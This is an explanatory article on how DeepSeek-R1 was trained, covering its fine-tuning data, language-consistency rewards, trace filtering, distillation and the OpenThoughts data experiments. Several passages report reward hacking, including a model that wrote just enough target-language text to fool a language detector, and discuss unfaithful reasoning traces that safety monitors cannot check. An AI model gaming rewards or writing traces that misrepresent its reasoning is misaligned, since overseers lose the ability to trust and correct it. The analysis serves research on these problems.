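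DeepSeek concludes in the supplement that rule-based rewards and judges given a reference answer both resist reward hacking well. It adds that such judges work best when the answer is a phrase or a single sentence and transfer poorly to long-form writing. The rejection sampling is only a weak test of the claim about hacking, because DeepSeek never trained Dev2 using V3's verdicts as rewards. In the RL stage that followed, rewards for reasoning problems again came from rules.

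### What the 800,000 examples contain

The counts and average lengths below are DeepSeek's. The shares of examples are calculated from the counts, and the shares of tokens from each count multiplied by its average length.

| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
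| STEM | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 100% | 5,355 | 100% |

Three quarters of the examples are mathematics or code, and they contain 92% of the tokens because their traces are long. SFT sums the loss over the tokens in each response, so unless the developer rescales it, the general examples have much less weight in training than their share of the examples.

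The table's four reasoning domains add up to about 627,000 examples, slightly more than the 600,000 given in DeepSeek's text, while its general domain has fewer than the 200,000 given there. The text lists some software-engineering examples with the non-reasoning data, and the table may count them as code, which could explain the difference.

The counts aren't enough to work out how many different problems the traces cover. DeepSeek's RL data included 26,000 mathematics prompts. If the mathematics traces came only from those prompts, DeepSeek kept about 15 per prompt on average, but it may have used many more prompts and kept fewer traces for each. DeepSeek also doesn't report a cap on traces per prompt or a breakdown by difficulty. Simple pooling favours easy problems, as Tong and colleagues found in an earlier dataset, but outsiders can't tell how much this happened here.

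For the general examples, DeepSeek reused parts of the data it had collected to fine-tune V3, covering writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. It added examples of program repair and web development. For some tasks, it prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before answering, but it included no reasoning for simple messages such as "hello". DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting, and wanted the reasoning to start from what the user needs. Human annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy.

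In one of these examples, a user requests a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The trace, which comes before the poem, includes a possible story about an underwater treasure hunt, the choice of a simple rhyme scheme and a plan for a twist. It resembles the mathematics traces in style, but V3 wrote it because it was prompted to produce this kind of reasoning, whereas RL had shaped how Dev2 reasoned about mathematics. DeepSeek calls such traces artificial and reports that they made the model better at noticing format requirements and interpreting what users want.

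DeepSeek released the model's weights and a few data samples, but not the full dataset. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a published commentary that objects to this lack of disclosure and to the difficulty of reproducing R1. Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions in total, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the supplement's table of RL data lists only about 80,000 reasoning prompts.

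The missing data also made it harder to settle a dispute over where R1's reasoning came from. Early media reports said OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denied this to the *Nature* referees. DeepSeek did acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI models. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, could not entirely rule out copying but thought other laboratories' replications had shown it was unnecessary.

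### The second fine-tuning, the last RL stage and the cost

DeepSeek produced Dev3 by fine-tuning V3-Base on the 800,000 examples for two to three epochs (passes through the data). Each batch held 128 examples of up to 32,768 tokens, so one epoch took roughly 6,300 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell gradually from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$.

The last RL stage turned Dev3 into R1 in 1,700 steps. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text at this stage. It continued to use rules to reward correct answers to reasoning problems. It added general prompts only in the final 400 steps, because learned models scored the responses for helpfulness and safety, and longer training against such models risked reward hacking.

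According to the supplement, the whole effort took 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 processors. R1-Zero took 101,000, training R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, or 3.4%. At the assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the data cost $10,000 out of $294,000. The total excludes V3-Base, on which the company had spent about $6 million according to Scientific American, and the table has no entry for the annotators' work.

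Collecting the traces took little compute, partly because the compute-intensive step, learning to solve the problems, had already happened during RL. Sampling takes less compute per correct trace when the model usually succeeds. Tong and colleagues had needed about 3,800 processor hours for a similar number of traces, even with a much smaller model, because it rarely solved the harder problems. The 5,000-hour figure would be higher if it included a share of the RL that made Dev2 so reliable and of R1-Zero's training, which supplied the cold start.

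### What changed at each stage

Guo and colleagues tested all five models on the same benchmarks. The table shows results for five of these benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and CNMO is the Chinese national high-school mathematics olympiad. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares responses to everyday requests with those of a baseline model, and the score is an adjusted share of wins. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages. Newer models have made the absolute scores outdated, but the differences between stages are still informative.

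| Benchmark (%) | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Dev1 scored lower than R1-Zero in mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the cold-start set. But Dev1 was made by briefly fine-tuning V3-Base, not R1-Zero, and V3-Base had scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training. A few thousand cleaned-up examples therefore produced about 70% of the AIME gain that took R1-Zero 10,400 RL steps. They also doubled the AlpacaEval score.

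RL on reasoning problems then raised Dev2's AIME score by 15 points and its CNMO score by 16. Its AlpacaEval score rose by less than 6 points, which is consistent with a reward that doesn't measure how well a response suits its reader.

Dev3's largest gain in the table was 19 points, on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek credits the general and software-engineering data for this and for the improvement on AlpacaEval. Dev3 also scored 4 points higher on AIME than Dev2, whose traces it was trained on. This is possible because the filter removed Dev2's wrong answers, so Dev3 was trained on answers that were better than Dev2's average. But the score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell from 91.9% to 86.4%, and the score on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, fell from 28.2% to 24.9%.

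The final stage added 25 points on AlpacaEval. DeepSeek describes its gains in mathematics and code as marginal. This is true of the AIME score but less true of competitive programming, where R1's rating on Codeforces problems rose from 1,746 to 2,029, the biggest increase of any stage.

Comparing Dev2 with Dev3 can't isolate the effect of the harvest, because DeepSeek changed several things between them. It went back to V3-Base, replaced a small cold-start set with a much larger one, and mixed in about 178,000 general examples. The 4-point gain on AIME is the net effect of all these changes. DeepSeek could have measured the harvest's contribution to R1 by applying the last RL stage directly to Dev2, or by fine-tuning V3-Base on the general examples alone before that stage, but it reports neither experiment. Dev3 had received no RL of its own, so the results do show that SFT on this mixture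 can give a fresh copy of V3-Base most of the mathematical ability that RL had produced.

### Where R1-Zero stayed ahead

R1 finished about 4 points behind R1-Zero on GPQA and about 9 points behind on CNMO. Guo and colleagues mark both gaps as statistically significant, along with R1's lead of only 2 points on AIME. The January preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* had reported lower scores for R1-Zero, 71.0% on AIME and 73.3% on GPQA. Those scores seemed to give the full pipeline a clear advantage over RL alone in competition mathematics, but the advantage almost disappears with the revised scores.

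DeepSeek doesn't explain the gap, but its training details suggest some possible reasons. For its last 2,200 steps, R1-Zero could use up to 65,536 tokens per response, twice the limit in Dev2's RL stage and in both rounds of fine-tuning. R1-Zero also received far more RL. R1's own training, including fine-tuning, took less than half as many processor hours as R1-Zero's. The reward for staying in one language may also have reduced performance a little. When DeepSeek tested that reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores held steady and coding scores fell slightly.

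R1-Zero's lead did not extend to programming. R1-Zero solved 17.1% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest questions, while Dev1 solved 23.2%, Dev2 30.4%, Dev3 33.2% and R1 34.4%. On medium problems, Dev3 did no better than Dev2.

### Small models trained on the same data

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, on the 800,000 examples. This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 72.6%. The choice of base model also mattered, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0%, about the same as a Qwen model with 14 billion.

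To test whether a small model could do as well through RL alone, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, using mathematics, code and science problems. The table compares the resulting model with the one of the same size trained on the 800,000 examples. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Benchmark (%) | 32B model, RL only | 32B model, SFT only | Dev2 |
|---|---|---|---|
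| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 63.5 |

Fine-tuning scored higher on every benchmark, by 26 points on AIME. The table includes Dev2 because Dev2 generated most of the reasoning traces. The supplement says at one point that R1 generated all 800,000 examples, but its detailed account lists the checkpoint from the first RL stage and V3 as the sources. The 32-billion-parameter model nearly matched Dev2 in mathematics but fell further behind on GPQA, perhaps because GPQA questions depend more on scientific knowledge, and a larger model can store more of it.

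DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the more efficient way to build a small reasoning model, but that progress beyond the best existing models may still require larger base models and more RL. The conclusion about distillation holds when a strong teacher already exists. The comparison does not count the RL that produced the teacher, and the RL-only model had no cold start to help it find correct solutions.

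RL can also work on small models. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. A later run of about 10,000 updates on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. DeepSeek chose this model because it predates OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, and so could not have learned from o1-style traces on the web. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored much higher, at 55.5%, but it started from the newer Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

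DeepSeek fine-tuned the six distilled models but did not run RL on them. It expected RL to improve them substantially and left that experiment to other researchers.

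## Filtering for readability and a single language

A filter that checks only the final answer accepts any trace with a correct answer, whatever its language or style. R1-Zero's training rewarded the answer and the tags around the reasoning, and its traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the mixing arose because V3-Base had learned mostly from text in those two languages. This mattered for the product because a user who asks in English may not be able to follow reasoning partly in Chinese.

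DeepSeek rewrote and translated the cold-start traces, rewarded use of the target language during RL, and dropped untidy traces from the correct ones it had collected for the second round of fine-tuning.

### Why outcome rewards leave the language free

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a formal account of the problem. They define language drift as the distance between the way people write a trace $z$ and answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and the way a model $\pi$ writes them:

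$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\right].$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of human text. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the model's distribution matches $P$, and it grows as the model gives less probability to text that people often write.

RL with a reward for correct answers depends only on the probability of the correct answer, summed over all the traces that could precede it. Sullivan and Koller prove that the traces can therefore drift arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward. SFT limits this drift because it fits the model to a fixed set of examples, so the readability of the model's traces depends heavily on the readability of those examples.

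They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers may have to give up some performance to keep traces readable. The theorem gives weaker support for this than it seems to, because their definition of drift includes changes in the answers as well as in the traces. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time whatever trace they write, and otherwise all give the same wrong answer. A model that copies their traces exactly but answers correctly 99.9% of the time has a drift of about 0.37. At 99.9999% the drift is about 1.06, and it keeps growing as accuracy approaches 100%, even though the traces stay the same. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people can't solve, a human-like trace followed by a correct answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning. But a model could also write a correct trace in plain language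 that few people would have thought of.

Sullivan and Koller trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, either with RL or with SFT on the dataset's worked solutions. Other small models then read growing portions of each trace, without the question, and predicted the answer it would reach. The RL traces were harder to follow than the SFT traces for Llama and Gemma, but there was almost no difference for Qwen. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, so Sullivan and Koller argue that drift arises when RL has to find new behavior instead of strengthening what a model can already do. This is plausible, but they tested only three models on one dataset, and other differences between the models could also explain the result.

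### Rewriting the cold-start traces

DeepSeek used rules to remove R1-Zero traces that were repetitive or mixed languages, then had V3 rewrite the rest to match the annotators' examples. It also instructed V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. The translation probably helped most with traces written entirely in the wrong language, since the rules had already removed the mixed ones.

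The rewriting also changed the voice. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid first-person pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek preferred traces that start by understanding the problem, then reason in detail, reflect and check the result. It says it made these choices mainly for the product, because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging.

R1-Zero gave only an answer after its reasoning, so V3 also wrote a short worked solution for each example. DeepSeek prompted V3 to stay consistent with the trace and add no new steps. DeepSeek acknowledges that the raw traces might contain useful ways of reasoning that people would not have thought of, which this kind of editing could remove.

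### The language-consistency reward

A clean cold start wasn't enough, because RL could bring the mixing back. DeepSeek therefore added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}.$$

A trace with 900 of its 1,000 words in the target language gets $900/1000 = 0.9$. DeepSeek adds this to the other rewards, so if the answer is correct and earns 1, the total is 1.9, leaving aside the format reward. A correct trace entirely in the target language gets 2. In the extreme case, a correct trace with no words in the target language gets 1, the same total as a wrong trace entirely in that language.

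The effect on training depends on the rest of the group, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose this trace is the only one in a group of eight that contains words from another language. If four of the eight answers are correct, including this one, the mixed trace has an advantage of 0.79 and the other correct traces have 0.98, so the penalty is mild. If all eight answers are correct, only the language reward differs, and the mixed trace gets −2.47, the same advantage as a single wrong answer among eight. GRPO therefore discourages mixing strongly on problems the model has already mastered, even though the rewards differ by only 0.1.

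DeepSeek tested this reward on its distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The traces' language consistency stayed stable with the reward but declined steadily during training without it. The reward slightly lowered coding scores but not mathematics scores, and DeepSeek accepted this loss for the sake of readability. The test covers one small model, and DeepSeek shows the results as curves without stating the size of the loss.

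### Other ways to reward one language

The French company Mistral gave its first reasoning models a small reward for keeping to one language. *Magistral* (2025) reports that early RL runs produced coherent text that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. During training, it removed formulas and code from the problem, the trace and the answer, then ran a language classifier on each. If all three were in the same language, the response earned 0.1 on top of the 1.0 for a correct answer in the right format. According to Mistral, the larger model, Magistral Medium, followed the user's language with little switching, even in languages outside the training set. The model had no cold start on reasoning traces, so rewriting traces isn't always necessary to keep their language consistent.

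Some later methods are stricter. *Think Natively* (2025) subtracts 1 unless both trace and answer are entirely in the language of the prompt. *R3S* (2026) gives a correct response the main reward of 1 only if its trace and answer are in the target language and pass some other quality checks. Otherwise, the correct response earns nothing. A wrong response that meets the same conditions earns 0.1, more than a correct response in the wrong language.

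| Method | Reward for language | Trace with 900 of 1,000 words in the target language |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Share of words in the target language | 0.9 |
| *Magistral* | 0.1 if problem, trace and answer match, otherwise 0 | Probably 0.1, if the classifier goes by the main language |
| *Think Natively* | 0 if fully consistent, otherwise −1 | −1 if the detector notices the other language |
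| *R3S* | Condition for the main reward | Depends on the detector's verdict |

Rewards based on a single verdict for the whole trace are open to reward hacking. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined M-Thinker, the method from *Think Natively*, which also rewards traces for agreeing with English reasoning. The resulting model often wrote poor text full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the target language to pass the language detector.

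A reward based on the share of words in the target language is harder to exploit this way, because every foreign word lowers it. But padding can raise it. Adding 1,000 filler words in the target language to the example trace would raise its reward from 0.9 to 0.95.

### What the harvest filter loses

DeepSeek doesn't say how much language mixing its filter allowed, or how many correct traces the filter removed for mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks.

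Filtering probably removed traces for hard problems most often. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Given Chinese prompts, the model wrote longer traces for harder problems. Its longer traces switched language slightly more often per token and used more of the other language. A long trace is also more likely to contain a paragraph or code block that the filter rejects.

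Suppose rejection sampling yields 1,800 correct traces from easy prompts and 200 from hard ones, as in the earlier example. If a style filter removes 5% of the easy traces and 40% of the hard ones, 1,710 and 120 remain, and the hard prompts' share falls from 10% to 6.6%. Sampling more from hard prompts could replace the lost traces, but the new ones would still favour solutions that the model can write in one language.

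Li and colleagues also found that R1 itself switched language on 27.1% of mathematics problems in Chinese, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero. R1's higher rate seems to contradict DeepSeek's account, and Li and colleagues suggest that their sampling method, which always picks the most likely next token, may be responsible. But R1 wrote only 0.38% of its tokens in another language, compared with 0.82% for R1-Zero, so its switches were more frequent but shorter. DeepSeek's reward allows this pattern, since a single English term in a Chinese trace of 1,000 words lowers the reward by only 0.001. Neither model switched language when prompted in English.

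### What forcing one language does to accuracy

Some language switches may help a model reason. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a Chinese trace uses the English word "undefined" for division by zero, which takes one token instead of two and is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives. They also found that a small model mixed languages more as RL training progressed, and that its mixed responses scored better than single-language ones in the same group. GRPO would then reinforce the mixing along with the correct answers.

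To test whether mixing languages improves answers, Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from producing any English words in response to Chinese prompts. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH-500 but rose on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The model had probably seen such questions mostly in Chinese, yet without the restriction it still tended to switch to English. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict which switches would help, and used it to allow, block or trigger them. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the examination questions, though the gains varied considerably between test splits.

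These experiments cover mathematics in two languages that the model handles well. Blocking words during generation is also crude and could itself cause some of the loss.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, used a gentler method on 11 languages. They began the model's trace with a sentence in the chosen language saying the model would think in it. The table shows averages for DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model. AIME here combines two years of the competition, and MGSM is a set of grade-school math problems.

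| Task | Traces in requested language, ordinary prompt | Traces in requested language, forced | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| GPQA | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| MGSM | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |

Forcing the model to use the requested language reduced the number of correct answers by a third on AIME but did not reduce it on the easy problems. On MGSM, the model already followed the request 94% of the time, so forcing changed little. Further training on 100 examples in a language made a smaller model follow requests for that language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

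Even the full R1 usually reasoned in English when Qi and colleagues asked it to reason in French. All of DeepSeek's RL questions were in Chinese or English, so its language reward never trained the model to reason in French.

Other work suggests that the drop in performance depends on the task and on how well the model handles the language. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that R1 may reason in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reviews studies in which reasoning in the user's language lowered accuracy on hard reasoning tasks but helped on questions about local culture. The losses were greatest in languages with little training data. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models usually made better use of Swahili and Telugu traces after translation into English. Part of the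 loss may therefore occur because models make poor use of even sound reasoning in these languages.

Magistral Medium learned to reason in the user's language during RL. It scored 73.6% on AIME 2024 in English, but between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) in the other six languages. Mistral suggests that the language constraint may be responsible for the lower scores, but it also notes a similar gap in the model before RL and reports no version trained without the language reward.

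### Readable, complete and faithful traces

A person can follow a readable trace, but the trace may not be faithful, which means it may not reflect the process that produced the model's answer. A model could write a clear derivation of an answer it had reached in some other way, and a reader could not tell from the text alone.

DeepSeek's rewriting shows how a trace can be readable without having played any part in producing the answer. R1-Zero generated its own trace before giving an answer, and V3 then replaced that trace with a more conversational one. Fine-tuning on the new version teaches a model to write in that style. A style filter can't test whether the trained model then relies on what it writes. The prompt for the worked solutions required V3 to be faithful to the trace, but this only makes the solution match the trace.

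DeepSeek says that R1's human-sounding patterns mainly reflect its engineers' choices and don't show that the model has human-like intelligence. The company also warns that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model too much. A "Hmm" or "let me check" in a trace may accompany a real check or may just be part of the style.

Researchers can't yet read a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures two other properties. Legibility is whether the user can follow the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A language model graded each from 0 to 4. A trace in the wrong language gets 0 for legibility but can still get 4 for coverage. The study used only correct responses to hard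 problems, where a model is more likely to need its written reasoning.

R1 scored 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage, and occasionally switched into Chinese. The other four models scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. These results suggest that the unreadable traces of R1-Zero are not typical of finished models, at least on benchmark questions. Emmons and colleagues checked the grader mainly on traces they had damaged on purpose, so it could miss kinds of obscurity they didn't test for.

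In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether reasoning traces help weaker models solve problems. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 models, gave two small models increasingly long portions of each correct trace, and recorded how often they could finish the problem. R1's traces were long and repetitive, but it ranked third of the 12. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ranked eleventh, despite its concise traces and a 99.7% legibility score from Emmons and colleagues. Magistral Small, one of the most concise models, ranked last. The pattern remained after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for trace length.

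A trace can thus be easy to read but leave out steps that a weaker model needs. This is a reason to be cautious about selecting training examples for tidiness, since the student is often a weaker model. However, the small models in this experiment read the traces in their prompts rather than training on them, so the ranking may not carry over to fine-tuning.

### When to select on style

The strongest reason to filter for style is that a correctness check doesn't remove traces that are garbled or mix languages. If those traces stay in the data, SFT will teach the next model to write them, and users and safety monitors will find its reasoning harder to inspect. Cleaning the examples also takes little compute compared with RL, and in DeepSeek's small-model test, rewarding the use of one language reduced performance only slightly.

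The best evidence of a large loss comes from Li et al. and Qi et al., who forced finished models to use a particular language. This differs from fine-tuning a model on traces that are already correct and in one language. DeepSeek could have measured its filter's effect by fine-tuning two copies of V3-Base, one with the correct traces that the filter removed and one without them, but it reports no such comparison.

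Discarding a trace also discards its solution, which matters little for an easy problem with dozens of other correct traces but a lot for a hard problem with only one. Rewriting keeps the solution but may remove text that helps the model even though it means nothing to a person. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Jose (2025) in which deleting seemingly nonsensical passages from models' traces considerably lowered performance. A developer could therefore discard untidy traces for problems that have plenty of clean ones, and translate or rewrite them for problems that don't. It would also make sense to check that a model can still reach the answer from a rewritten trace.

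## OpenThoughts: experiments on which traces to keep

DeepSeek kept only correct traces from its RL checkpoint, but it published no comparison with a dataset that included the wrong ones. The OpenThoughts project, which develops open datasets for reasoning models, ran such comparisons for most steps in building a dataset. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments. The project's earlier 114,000-example dataset had kept mathematics and code traces only if they passed answer matching or unit tests. After the experiments, the team stopped filtering answers.

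### The pipeline experiments

In each experiment, the team built a dataset of 31,600 questions and traces, with DeepSeek-R1 as the default teacher. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the model's scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. They varied one stage of the pipeline at a time and kept the best option for the next stage. The table gives one comparison from each stage.

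| Stage | Training questions | Comparison | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question source | Code | Best or worst of 27 sources | 38.8 or 21.6 |
| Mixing sources | Code | Best 2 or best 16 sources | 41.3 or 36.4 |
| Choosing questions | Code | Hardest or random | 43.0 or 39.7 |
| Answers per question | Science | 16 or 1 | 36.2 or 35.0 |
| Filtering answers | Mathematics | Verified or random | 40.0 or 41.6 |
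| Teacher | Mathematics | QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 or 41.6 |

The standard errors are around half a point. They come from repeated evaluations of each model, so they leave out variation between training runs. Gaps of about a point are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

The source of the questions mattered most. The best code source was a forum where programmers compete to write the shortest program, and the worst was a collection of requests for database queries. Selecting hard questions also helped. For code, GPT-4o-mini rated each question's difficulty. For mathematics and science, the team kept the questions that got the longest responses from a small model. Neither method needs a reference answer.

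### What verifying answers added

To test answer filters, the team generated 63,200 traces, applied each filter, and trained on 31,600 of the traces that passed. The baseline used a random half of the traces. These are some of the results for mathematics questions.

| Filter | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200 traces) | 41.9 | 65.6 | 15.2 | 46.4 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 | 14.9 | 46.7 |
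| Remove non-English answers | 41.1 | 63.1 | 14.2 | 48.6 |
| Keep answers GPT-4o-mini judges correct | 40.0 | 61.4 | 13.1 | 48.3 |
| Remove long paragraphs | 38.0 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 46.8 |

Verification lowered the overall average by 1.6 points and the mathematics average by 3.4. For code, the best filter was a small classifier trained to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's. For science, the best filter kept the eight longest of 16 answers. Neither filter checks correctness, and neither clearly beat training on all the answers.

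This is weaker evidence against correctness filtering than it seems, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had no reference answer and was a much weaker model than the one it was grading. Guha and colleagues don't report its error rates. Suppose that 80% of the traces were correct, and that the judge accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected a tenth of the correct ones. Filtering would reduce the share of wrong traces only from 20% to 12%, and the rejected correct traces might come mostly from hard questions. DeepSeek used rules and a judge that had the reference answer, so its filter was probably more accurate.

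The table also includes filters similar to DeepSeek's readability filter, which removed answers with mixed languages or long paragraphs. Removing non-English answers made little difference overall. Removing answers with very long paragraphs cut the average code score by more than half. The reason is unclear, since all the training questions were mathematical.

### Several answers per question

With the dataset fixed at 31,600 examples, taking 16 answers per question means using about 2,000 questions instead of 31,600. On science questions, using 16 answers raised the average score from 35.0 to 36.2 when the team had removed exact duplicates, and from 35.5 to 35.7 when it had not. On mathematics questions, four answers per question worked best and 16 came second. Extra answers to the same questions were therefore about as useful as answers to new questions.

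The main benefit is that a developer with few good questions can make 16 times as many examples from them. The project's final dataset has 1.2 million examples from about 75,000 questions. Keeping all 16 answers also gives every question equal weight, which avoids the bias towards easy prompts that rejection sampling creates. But the benefit of more traces was small in the filtering experiment, where training on all 63,200 traces scored only 0.3 points higher than training on a random half.

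Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found much the same with a correctness filter. They sampled 64,000 traces for each of several splits, ranging from 128 traces for each of 500 questions to four for each of 16,000, and kept the correct ones. Each of four student models had almost the same mathematics scores with every split.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the full dataset produced OpenThinker3-7B. It averaged 55.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. The two models differ in base model, teacher, questions and dataset size, so this gap isn't evidence about filtering.

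### Choosing a teacher

Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and code, even though R1 itself scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. A third teacher was Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and models trained on its traces scored more than 10 points lower than those trained on R1's.

The style of the traces may explain part of this. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports improving Qwen2.5-7B by removing the training traces that most often branched off into a new approach. Similarity to the student's own writing may also matter. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that a student could learn more from model-written traces with wrong answers than from correct human-written ones, and attributes the difference to this similarity.

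The project's later work on agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, also found that the strongest model is not necessarily the best teacher. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 sources of tasks and again found that the source mattered most, but mixing sources worked better than before. The four best sources together averaged 18.2% on three benchmarks. The best one alone averaged 16.7% and mainly improved software repair. Relying on one or two sources may therefore suit a narrow set of skills better than a broad one.

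### Corrupting content or structure

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged correct traces to find out which parts matter. This team, which is not the one that studied language mixing, started with 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

The researchers corrupted the content of the traces by replacing digits with random digits or removing phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". They corrupted the structure by having another model divide each trace into steps. They then deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other traces. They left the worked solution at the end of each response intact. In a separate test, they trained on an equal number of traces that reached wrong answers.

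| Training traces | Average on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All "wait"-type phrases removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced | 44.5% |

The paper reports an average of 56.7% for the original model, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%. With the corrected average, the model trained on shuffled traces scored slightly higher than the original, not slightly lower as it appears from the printed average.

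Training on traces with wrong answers produced about three quarters of the improvement that training on correct traces did. Most of the gap comes from AIME 2024, where the model trained on wrong answers scored 30.0% and the one trained on correct answers scored 40.0%, a difference of three questions out of 30.

Damaging the structure of the traces did more harm. Models trained on shuffled steps learned phrases such as "Alternatively" and "Wait" but not when to use them, and began over 92% of their responses with such a phrase, before there was anything to reconsider.

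The collapse when all digits were random shows that content matters too. A calculation may explain why 70% corruption did so little harm. If each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one from 0 to 9, the correct digit appears with probability $0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37$ and each other digit with probability 0.07. The correct digit is still by far the most likely, so the student can learn it. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, and the traces contain no information about arithmetic.

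### Why wrong traces can still teach

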